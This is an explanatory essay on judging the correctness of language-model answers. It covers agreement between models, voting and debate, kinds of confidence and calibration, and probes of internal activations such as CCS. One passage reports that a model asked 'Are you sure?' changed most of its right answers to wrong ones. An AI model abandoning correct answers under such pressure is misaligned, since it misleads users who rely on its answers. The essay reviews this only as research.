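The drops in accuracy on Com2Sense look more like a fault in the data than an effect of voting. For GPT-OSS-20B to fall from 63% to 39% with voting, nearly all its samples would have to be right when the majority was right, and close to 40% of them right when the majority was wrong. So many close votes would make the majority answer unstable, but it changed between temperatures in only 1.5% of cases on Com2Sense, the lowest rate of the four benchmarks. Perhaps the two accuracy figures come from different sets of responses, or the software misread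 some of the responses.

When a question has only two possible answers, all the wrong votes go to the same option. In that respect, two-answer questions are the least favourable setting for polling, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable. Their results are a fair test of polling on yes-or-no questions but are probably too pessimistic about questions with many possible answers. Still, when several of the models missed the same question from MATH, where wrong answers could differ, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

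Humanity's Last Exam is a special case because its makers tested candidate questions on leading models and kept those the models failed. We should expect accuracy far below 50% on yes-or-no questions chosen this way, even if the same models do well on expert questions in general. The benchmark shows that models can share confident errors, but not how common those errors are.

### Agreement where no answer is right

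Models might agree because they know the same facts. To test this, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told models to choose A, B, C or D after reading each one. No choice was correct, so any agreement couldn't come from shared knowledge.

Some pairs of models still agreed above chance, with a Cohen's κ of up to 0.35. This measure subtracts the agreement expected from how often each model chooses each letter, so a shared tendency to choose B can't explain the result. If both models use the four letters equally often, a κ of 0.35 means they choose the same letter on 51% of strings instead of 25%. The pattern was similar at temperatures of 0 and 1.

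The control shows that models can agree without any shared knowledge of the answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the correlation comes from shared biases in the models' weights, but the models might also be responding to the same visible cue. The sample string printed in the paper contains the letter d three times and no a, b or c, so a person told to choose might well say D. The figure of 0.35 is also the highest for any pair. And the control doesn't show how much of the agreement on real questions comes from such habits, because a question about tax law gives a model far more information than a random string does.

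### The Surprisingly Popular rule

Voting fails when most people believe the same falsehood. Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a remedy in 2017, which asks people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Take the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) In an example from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, 80% of people say yes and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% know better, but also know that the mistake is common, and expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is

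0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%.

"Yes" gets 80% of the votes, below the predicted 92%, and "no" gets 20%, above the predicted 8%. The rule therefore selects "no", even though it lost the vote.

The rule needs honest answers, unbiased predictions and a minority who know the truth and expect others to miss it. If nobody knows the answer, the gap between votes and predictions reflects something other than knowledge of it. The rule is poorly suited to samples from one model, because copies of the same network contain no informed minority. Pooling different models could supply one, if some models have information that others lack and can predict the others' mistakes.

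In the experiments, the signal favoured correct answers on some benchmarks and wrong answers on others. Applied to each model's own samples, the rule was right on 60–82% of BoolQ questions but only 8–29% of those from Humanity's Last Exam. Majority voting had similar accuracy, possibly because the rule can return the majority answer. If all 25 sampled answers are yes, for example, any average prediction below 100% makes yes "surprisingly popular".

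The paper describes the pooled result on Humanity's Last Exam in two ways. Its main text reports that reversing the rule gives 80% accuracy, so the rule itself is right only about 20% of the time, much worse than tossing a coin. Its appendix cites the same benchmark as one where models have an informed minority and the rule brings "large gains". Both could be true if the gains are measured against majority voting. The paper elsewhere mentions an accuracy of 5.7% on this benchmark without saying which method produced it. If that is the pooled majority vote, 20% is a large gain. The results for individual models don't support the appendix, since the biggest gain over majority voting was about five points, or two questions out of 35.

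Ai and colleagues study a version that infers the predictions from correlations between models' answers. They prove that, in their setting, the true answer's expected lead is no larger under this version than under majority voting. They attribute this to the rule correcting a bias that is typical of human crowds but, they think, weaker in language models.

### Agreement after discussion

Models can also read each other's answers and revise their own. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of discussion from that of voting. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks, then went through two, three or five rounds of discussion before a final vote. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy averaged 72.1% for one copy, 76.9% for a vote without discussion and 73.8% for the best form of discussion. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

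Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each copy keeps a tally for every answer and adds one whenever another copy gives it. Suppose a copy starts with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5. It then reads an answer from a copy with the same belief. With probability 3/5 that answer is right and the belief rises to 4/6, and with probability 2/5 it is wrong and the belief falls to 3/6. The expected belief afterwards is

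3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5,

exactly what it was before. Discussion moves individual beliefs, but on average not towards the truth.

The theorem assumes that copies only count answers, so it leaves out the best reason to expect discussion to work, which is that a good argument should persuade more than a bad one. Average accuracy did stay roughly flat over the rounds, so the arguments these small models produced seem to have added little. Among the exceptions, Qwen copies with assigned roles such as doctor and psychologist reached 84.2% on medical exam questions with discussion and 82.4% with voting alone.

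Models can also come to agree because they see each other's answers. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu let groups of models revise their answers after seeing a count of the others' answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached a correct consensus 71–100% of the time, compared with 0–32% for groups that started mostly wrong. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 models didn't help, and mixed groups did worse than their best member. Because the models saw no arguments, these results are more about conformity than debate.

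When models discuss a question, some may change a right answer to a wrong one. Blocking only these harmful revisions would require already knowing which original answers were right, which is what agreement was meant to help determine. Five models that agree after a discussion may have been split three to two before it, so anyone who wants to use agreement as evidence should record the answers before the models see each other's.

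### When agreement between models carries weight

Agreement between two models is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when the second model is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistakes. Choosing models from different companies does little to ensure that. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models from Google. It was only 0.07 between a leading judge and a small open one.

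Judges need to be accurate as well as independent. These small judges were right on about 66% of items. If one of them had a correlation of 0.07 with a judge that is right 92% of the time, the answers they agreed on would be right about 94% of the time, much like those of two leading judges. But they would agree on only about 65% of items, and the small judge would be wrong in most of the disagreements. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three strongest judges alone reached 93.3%.

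Two models are more likely to make independent errors if they use different evidence than if they are merely different networks. If one model calculates a loan repayment without tools and another runs a program, an arithmetic error is unlikely to affect both, although both may still misread the terms of the loan. If one model answers a question about a drug dose from memory and another consults the current national guideline, a match is good evidence that the remembered dose isn't out of date. If both retrieve the same web page, their agreement adds little to the evidence from the page itself. Training on separate data could also make errors more independent, but developers rarely disclose enough for a user to tell how much two training sets overlap.

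A small set of labelled questions can be used to estimate how much a match between two models raises the chance that their answer is right. Suppose model A is wrong on 40 of 200 labelled questions, and model B gives the same wrong answer on 6 of those 40, or 15%. If B also matches 90% of A's right answers, a match multiplies the odds that A is right by 6, raising the probability from 80% to 96%. With only 40 errors in the sample, the true rate of matching wrong answers could easily be 7% or 29% instead of 15%, and the estimate applies only to questions like the ones in the set.

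## What a model's confidence is about

Comparing models requires a second model and, ideally, some labelled questions. A user with one model and one answer can get a confidence score with little extra work. But "confidence" can mean the probability of the answer's tokens, the probability the model assigns to the answer being true, or a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. All three can be high when the answer is wrong.

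### Three quantities called confidence

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney (it is Canberra). The *token probability* is the probability the model gave "Sydney" as its next token, say 0.7. At a temperature of 1, about 70% of samples would start with the same word, so for one-word answers the token probability is close to a measure of agreement between samples, and no samples have to be drawn. It is high for a wrong answer whenever the model tends to repeat that error. It can also be low for a right answer, because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" split the probability between them.

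Software can compute token probability in more than one way. Before answering a multiple-choice question, a model might give the letter B a probability of 0.06, the other letters 0.04 in total, and the remaining 0.90 to words like "The" that could start a sentence. Its confidence in B is then 6% if every token counts, or 60% if only the letters count. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared the two definitions on five small models and found that the choice changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, the error was 0.891 by one definition and 0.066 by the other.

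Token probability is harder to interpret for reasoning models. Once a model has written "so the total is 42", it will give 42 a probability near 1 as the final answer, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

*P(True)* comes from a second step in which the model reads the question and its own answer. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, use a template that ends "Is the answer correct? (a) Yes (b) No" and compute

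P(True) = P(a) / (P(a) + P(b)).

If the model gives (a) a probability of 0.6 and (b) 0.2, P(True) is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Different wordings of an answer no longer split the probability between them, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" can both score highly. But if the model wrote "Sydney" because its training text often links Sydney with Australia, the same link may lead it to choose "Yes" when it evaluates the answer. A general tendency to choose "Yes" would have the same effect.

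A model produces its *stated confidence*, such as "95%", token by token, like any other text, and nothing in the procedure forces the number to match a probability inside the network. The model may write "95%" after a wrong answer just because high numbers are common in such sentences. But the number isn't arbitrary. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models form an internal estimate while answering, before anyone asks for a rating, and retrieve it later. The estimate contains information that the token probabilities lack.

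What a confidence score measures also depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a score given before the answer estimates how likely the model is to solve the question, while a score given afterwards estimates how likely that particular answer is to be right. Only the later score can help choose among different answers to the same question, for example by weighting votes.

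### Calibrated but uninformative

Two hypothetical models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A gives a confidence of 70% for every answer, while Model B gives 95% for its right answers and 85% for its wrong ones.

| | Seven right answers | Three wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 95% | 85% | 0.29 | 1 |

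Model A is like the weather forecaster who always gives the yearly average. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but can't be used to identify any of its errors, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out. Model B is badly overconfident about its errors, yet a 90% confidence threshold removes all of them. A few labels would also be enough to correct Model B's numbers, but no correction would make Model A's useful.

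A model can score well on a test of confidence without being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, then asked how confident they were from 1 to 100. A model gained that number of points if its answer was right and lost that number if it was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, 69.0, which Saadat and Nemzer take as a sign of good calibration. But it got 169 questions right and 31 wrong, so it would also have averaged (169 − 31) / 200 × 100 = 69.0 by stating 100 every time. GPT-5.2 averaged 42.7, with 133 right answers and 67 wrong ones. Had it stated the same confidence every time, it could have averaged at most 33. Its confidence must therefore have been higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones, which the score doesn't establish for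 Gemini.

### Why calibration does not carry over

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, and accuracy depends on the questions. If the questions get harder and a model's confidence falls by less than its accuracy, the model becomes more overconfident. Suppose a model states an average confidence of 85% on an easy exam, where it is right 95% of the time, and 75% on a hard one, where it is right 55% of the time. Someone who corrects its confidence using the hard exam will subtract 20 points. On the easy exam, the same correction lowers 85% to 65%, which is 30 points too low instead of 10.

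*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a preregistered study of 11 models. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school entrance exam but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

To vary only the difficulty of the question, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death and to state the probability that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables supplied the real probabilities. For the one-year range, models stated 34.2% on average, but the real figure was 9.6%. Reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150. The prompt gives the width of the range, so a model can easily infer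 the question's difficulty, which it can't do in most hard-to-check tasks.

Training can improve a model's calibration on new kinds of questions but still leave it worse than on familiar ones. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to state the confidence given by a classifier trained on labelled examples of its internal states. Calibration error fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on questions like those in training and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other kinds, where it was still almost five times as high.

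Selecting questions that a model gets wrong can make it look overconfident. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 90 right. On a test made only of the ten it missed, it would state 90% confidence and get none right. Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions in much the same way. This partly explains the calibration errors above 80% that Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page reports for the exam's launch. Newer models weren't used to select the original questions, but many are still badly calibrated on them. The most accurate model on the leaderboard gets 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39%, and the next most accurate gets 46.5% right with an error of 20%.

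### Two models on 100 trivia questions

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results for stated confidence. The researchers asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 100 questions from TriviaQA, and each model gave an answer and a confidence together. In later calls, each model rated the same answer again and answered the question three more times. Agreement was the share of those three samples that matched the original answer. After the researchers dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek had nine errors and Sonnet had eight.

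| AUROC | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Confidence stated in a later call | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of the first and third rows | 0.973 | 0.926 |

(Meyer and colleagues call the later rating P(True), but the model writes it as a number, so it counts as stated confidence here.)

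All three extra samples supported four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. A right answer can at best tie with an error that has unanimous support, so DeepSeek's AUROC for agreement couldn't have exceeded (5 + 4 × ½) / 9, or 0.78, even if every right answer had unanimous support.

Stated confidence was lower for most of these repeated errors than for right answers. An AUROC of 0.956 means that when each of DeepSeek's errors is paired with each right answer, the error ranks higher in stated confidence in only 4.4% of pairs. Even if the four unanimous errors accounted for all of those pairs, they would still rank below about 90% of the right answers on average. Stated confidence therefore contained information about repeated errors that the extra samples did not.

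The comparison is somewhat unfair to agreement. Three samples allow only four possible scores, which produces many ties. The software that matched samples was also used for grading, where it missed some equivalent answers, such as "Hazell" and "James Hazell", so it may have undercounted agreement. With nine errors, a single one can change the AUROC by up to 0.11.

The answer key also affected how well calibrated the models appeared. Automatic grading put their accuracy at 86% and 88%. When Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand, accuracy rose to 91% and 92%, and calibration looked much better because confident correct answers were no longer counted as errors.

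Finally, they kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence in two other ways, as a probability of being right and as a probability of being wrong (subtracted from one). Scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and four to nine answers per model (4–9%) crossed a threshold of 0.8 that is meant to catch eight or nine errors. Sonnet's AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.927 with one wording and 0.909 with the other.

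### Ratings near the ceiling

Other studies find that models state high confidence almost regardless of accuracy. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters 524 TriviaQA questions. On average, 91.7% of their confidence ratings were 95 or higher, and AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. Asking for one of ten verbal labels instead of a number lowered the accuracy of five models to below 5%.

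Ghosh and colleagues found a similar ceiling in their small Qwen2.5 models, where 13,121 of 15,000 numerical ratings were 90 or higher. They also had the models express confidence as a verbal label and as a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between the three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, so confidence in one format was a poor predictor of confidence in another.

Cacioli used TriviaQA, as did Meyer and colleagues, so the subject matter can't explain their different results. Model size may, since small models seem to give high ratings by default. But the prompts also differed, and nobody has tested both sets of models with the same prompt. Size could also explain why agreement predicted correctness better than stated confidence in Ghosh and colleagues' study but worse in Meyer and colleagues', because ratings that are all near the maximum do little to separate correct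 answers from wrong ones. The number of samples may also matter, since Ghosh and colleagues measured agreement with ten samples and Meyer and colleagues used three.

Large models' stated confidence isn't always a good guide to correctness either. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four larger non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o, on harder factual and exam questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.51–0.68, compared with 0.62–0.80 for token probability. Kumaran also tested four reasoning models but had token probabilities for only two of them. For those two, stated confidence did better than token probability in four of seven combinations of model and question set.

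Two leading models can also differ in the confidence they state on the same task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models 41 questions to answer from financial and insurance documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 answers, of which 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated at least 90 for 97 answers, of which 94.8% were right, and a number in the 80s for another 20, of which 65% were right. The task and the way of asking were the same, so the difference must come from the models.

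Grading also affects how common confident errors appear. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, six models gave confidence scores of at least 80 for 72% of their wrong answers. A provisional regrading accepted some answers that the original software had rejected, which reduced that share to about half.

Small models can be extremely overconfident on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with up to ten options per question, and found that the models' stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. On easier tests, the models' stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as their token probabilities.

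### When choices contradict stated confidence

If a model's stated confidence of 90% reflects how likely it thinks it is to be right, that confidence should guide its choices when something is at stake. Ghosh and colleagues offered models one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing, so answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the probability of being right is above two thirds. Yet on questions where the models had stated 90% or more, they passed 26.8% of the time.

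Pal and colleagues asked seven models for the probability of future events, then let them bet at the odds on a forecasting site. A model that gives an event an 80% probability should bet on "yes" if the market's odds imply 60%. Deferring to the market might justify a smaller bet, but not a bet on "no". However confidence was measured and the goal was set, no model's bets matched the side its confidence favoured in more than 79% of cases. Six of the seven had always picked the right side in a simpler version with a fair coin, so most could do the basic task. Better calibration was only weakly correlated with more consistent choices, at an average of 0.17 across this and two other experiments.

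A follow-up question can also override a model's stated confidence. When Saadat and Nemzer asked GPT-5.2 "Are you sure?", it changed 72 of its 133 right answers to wrong ones and corrected only six errors, even though its stated confidence had partly distinguished its right answers from its errors.

Kumaran found much more consistency between models' stated confidence and their behavior than Pal and colleagues did. After answering a question and rating its confidence, each model decided in a separate step whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 in AUROC on average. The two studies may differ because deciding whether to show an answer is similar to rating confidence in it, whereas betting also requires a comparison with the odds.

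This gap could arise even if stated confidence only estimated correctness. For example, if a model withholds every answer it rates below 70, the rating predicts the decision perfectly but correctness only roughly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain in the non-reasoning models. For ratings on a verbal scale, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This suggests that stated confidence partly measures how ready a model is to commit to an answer, regardless of the evidence for it.

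### Training a model to state its agreement rate

Measuring agreement takes many samples, so a model that could state its own agreement rate would save most of the cost. Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to do something like this in a second preregistered study, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). The procedure had four steps:

1. Draw ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions.
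2. Count how many are correct and turn the count into a target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.
3. Keep only questions whose most common answer is correct.
4. Train the model to give its most common answer followed by the target.

The attempt failed. On new questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy dropped 7.6 percentage points. Most of the targets were high because only questions the model usually got right had been kept, so the model had almost no examples of when to state a low number.

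In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. The model now stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% for nearly every answer. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it rated 95% and 22.3% of those it rated 5%. A control with randomly reassigned targets stayed at an AUROC of 0.501, so the targets must have carried useful information. Accuracy still fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

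But the targets were based on how many samples were correct, not on how often the samples agreed. Cacioli describes the targets as coming from the model's own samples and not from an external source of correctness, yet counting correct samples requires an answer key. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, their agreement is 100%, but the training target is 5%. The AUROC of 0.999 that Cacioli reports for "self-consistency" over ten samples has the same problem. It shows that a model tends to be right again on questions it usually gets right, and measuring this requires labels.

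Training a model on its real agreement rates would remove the need for labels, but its stated confidence would then measure consistency rather than correctness. A model that learned the task perfectly would state 95% when about 95% of its samples give the same answer, even if that answer were wrong. This would take less compute than drawing ten samples, but it would be no better for finding errors. For DeepSeek's four unanimous errors, it could be worse than the confidence the model already states, because the training would raise their ratings to match the agreement.

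## Structure in a model's internal states

A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in many samples and may state high confidence in it. But the model also computes many internal values that don't appear in its answers, and some of these might distinguish the misconception from the truth. If so, someone who can read those values could find repeated errors that comparing samples would miss.

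### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

A network's activations, also called hidden states, consist of one list of numbers per layer for every token. The smallest model in this section has 768 numbers per list, and larger ones have several thousand. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training the probe on labelled statements, without changing the network, can produce weights that give true statements high scores and false ones low scores.

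Hard-to-check tasks come without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a substitute. They write each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text in this *contrast pair* must be true and the other false, even if nobody knows which. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses that fact to train a probe:

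1. Run the model on both texts of every pair and record the activations at the last token.
2. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the easiest difference for a probe to find would be the last word.
3. Train a probe that gives the "Yes" text a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" text a probability p⁻.
4. Answer each question with the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Above 0.5 means yes.

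Training in step 3 minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over all pairs:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the confidence term is zero when at least one of them is 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Both terms are necessary because a probe can make either one zero by always giving the same answer. Always answering 0.5 makes the consistency term zero but the confidence term 0.25, and always answering 0 makes the confidence term zero but the consistency term 1.

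The hope behind the method runs as follows:

1. A model that predicts text well has learned to represent whether statements are true.
2. This representation gives opposite values to a statement and its negation.
3. Few other features in a language model do the same.
4. So a probe that meets the consistency requirement has probably found truth.

The results gave the idea some support. Over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted to contain equal numbers of each option, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This didn't mislead most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. In that case at least, CCS recovered information from the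 model's internal states that was missing from its output.

### Any yes-or-no feature satisfies the loss

Premise 3 is the weak one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss doesn't favour truth over any other way of sorting questions into two groups.

Take any yes-or-no feature h of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, and write h = 1 for yes and h = 0 for no. Now consider a probe with

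p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

The consistency term is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0. The confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The total loss is therefore 0, the lowest possible. The probe's answer to the question is ½(h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h, which indicates whether the number of letters is even.

A set of 100 yes-or-no questions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and for each of these there is a probe with zero loss. Only one set of answers is correct, and the loss does not depend on which one it is.

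Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers the values in between. Suppose a probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2. Replacing each value with one minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The original confidence term changes from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards values near 0 but not values near 1. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as an unmotivated quirk and use a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.01 in both cases. With this version, reversing the answers to any selection of questions leaves the loss unchanged.

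The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can use only what the activations contain, and they may not contain the parity of the letters in a usable form. This restricts the probe less than it seems during training, because a probe with 4,000 weights can fit almost any assignment of answers to 1,000 questions, but an assignment without a pattern won't generalize to new questions. The practical question is which pattern training finds first, and the loss doesn't determine that.

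### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues gave DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B film reviews, with contrast pairs that called each review positive or negative. On the plain reviews, CCS and two simpler label-free methods classified most reviews correctly. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the true labels fell to 50%, which is chance, and the simpler methods sorted reviews by the added word instead. CCS's results varied with its random starting weights, and many of its 50 probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

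Real reviews would not end this way, so another experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, positive or negative. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. In T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, this pattern was clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be detecting whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the text, rather than representing Alice's beliefs.

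An added word can mislead CCS even though both texts in a pair end with the same word. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain this by combinations of features. Suppose one number in the activations is +3 when a text combines "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −3 otherwise, while a second number is +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. Both numbers have opposite signs within every pair, so both are negation-consistent. At equal weights, a probe using the first number has a loss of about 0.002 and a probe using the second has a loss of about 0.07, because the first number's values are larger. Training therefore reaches a low loss sooner by using the first number, and the output of a probe that does so indicates which word was added.

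The same reasoning explains why the consistency requirement seems to matter so little. Let X and Y be the values of a feature for the two texts in a pair, each with an average of zero after step 2. Then

variance of (X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY).

The first two terms are large when the values are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Minimizing the CCS loss is therefore close to finding whatever varies most between the two texts. Principal component analysis finds this directly, without a consistency requirement, and in the experiments its answers matched those of CCS more often than the two methods' accuracies alone would predict.

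Truth may still be the feature that varies most in a given dataset, as it apparently was for the plain reviews, but checking this requires labels. In more recent stress tests, Canavan and colleagues found that prominent features other than truth still reduced the accuracy of every method they tried.

### Removing a distraction without labels

Laurito and colleagues remove some of these distractions before training the probe. They average the activations of the two texts in each pair, cluster the pairs by these averages, and carry out step 2 separately in each cluster. In the example, one cluster contains the "Banana" pairs. Every "positive" text there has +3 for the combination, so subtracting the cluster average leaves 0. The truth value remains because it is +1 for some of those texts and −1 for others. It can't influence the clustering because averaging the two texts of a pair cancels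 it.

On reviews with random words added, cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77, and that of the principal-component method from 0.51 to 0.81. A probe trained with labels reached 0.94, so the activations contained the information needed for higher accuracy. Cluster normalisation uses no labels, but Laurito and colleagues used some in preliminary experiments that showed where probes were more accurate, and chose the layer from those results. The advantage over ordinary normalisation also appeared at other layers, so it doesn't depend on that choice.

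Cluster normalisation can't remove every feature that could be mistaken for truth. For example, a model might represent what a typical person would say about each statement. Like truth, this value has opposite signs within a pair and cancels when the pair is averaged, so clustering doesn't remove it. Laurito and colleagues say their method does not separate knowledge from simulated knowledge of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in methods that test for additional logical properties, because a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the facts.

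Evidence is mixed on whether CCS probes pick up a character's opinion when the text doesn't state it. Farquhar and colleagues showed Chinchilla examples in which Alice, an opponent of capitalism, always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies. Nearly half the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answers on new company texts, while the simpler methods mostly gave the right topic. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result on three other models, where CCS was accurate with and without their correction.

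### Which end of the probe means "true"

Even when a probe separates true answers from false ones, it doesn't show which group is true. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ for every question reverses all the answers and leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and reported the higher accuracy, so a probe that was right on 29% of questions would count as 71% accurate. Farquhar and colleagues also used accuracy to choose which group to label true.

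Identifying the better end takes few labels. If one end is right 71% of the time and the other 29%, 21 labelled questions will identify the better one about 98% of the time. Burns and colleagues suggest that statements joined by "and" could in principle replace the labels. Joining a true statement to a false one makes a false statement, so the end where these combinations fall should be the false one. But a feature that tracks what Alice believes would pass the same test if Alice is logical.

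Choosing a prompt also requires outside information. Farquhar and colleagues found that the probes did poorly with a plain prompt on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions. The probes did better with an added instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths. Nothing in the unlabelled data showed which prompt would work better.

### Finding the direction with labels

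Probes trained on labelled answers can do very well on questions where the model's own confidence is a poor guide to correctness. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of 11 models as they processed correct and incorrect answers to the same TruthfulQA questions. They used the labels to find a few directions in which the two groups differ most, and computed the average position of each group. A new answer's score depends on how much closer it is to one average than to the other. For example, an answer at distance 2 from the correct average and 3 from the incorrect one scores 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73.

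The table compares the AUROC of this score for Qwen2-7B with that of P(True), the model's own probability that an answer is correct.

| | TruthfulQA | SciQ (science exams) | FEVER (fact checking) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to labelled averages | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| P(True) | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Reading the activations has a large advantage over asking the model on TruthfulQA, but adds little on the other three datasets. In another comparison in the same paper, P(True) for this model on TruthfulQA is 0.64, which is still far below 0.93.

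The models in this study read answers that someone else had written. Cho and colleagues leave tests on a model's own answers to future work, so the score of 0.93 doesn't measure how well the method would catch a model's own errors. Every stage of the method also depends on labels, which determine the two averages, the directions and the layer. A moderate number of labels may be enough, though. On Qwen2-7B, the AUROC was 0.64 with 10 labelled answers, 0.78 with 25, 0.87 with 100 and 0.91 with 400.

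The larger difficulty is that probes need labels from similar questions. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on the other three datasets, depending on the model. On the HaluEval dataset they scored 0.18 to 0.47, so they usually rated the wrong answer higher. Probes trained on HaluEval's own labels reached 0.99 there for some models, using a direction almost perpendicular to the one from TruthfulQA. Training on several labelled datasets at once raised the average AUROC on datasets left out of training to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-trained models. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes a detector trained on one labelled reasoning benchmark that selects correct answers on others, so some signals may transfer better than these.

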